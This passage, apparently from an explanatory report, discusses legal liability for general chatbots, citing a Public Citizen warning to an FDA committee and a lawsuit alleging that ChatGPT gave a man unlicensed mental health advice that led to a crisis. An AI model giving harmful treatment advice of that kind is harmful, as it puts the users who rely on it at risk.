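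Michael Abrams of Public Citizen also warned the FDA committee that companies may use authorisation to shield themselves when harmed users seek redress. Courts may have to decide how older laws apply to general chatbots. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). If the suit succeeds, the maker of a general chatbot could be liable for advice that it never advertised as treatment.
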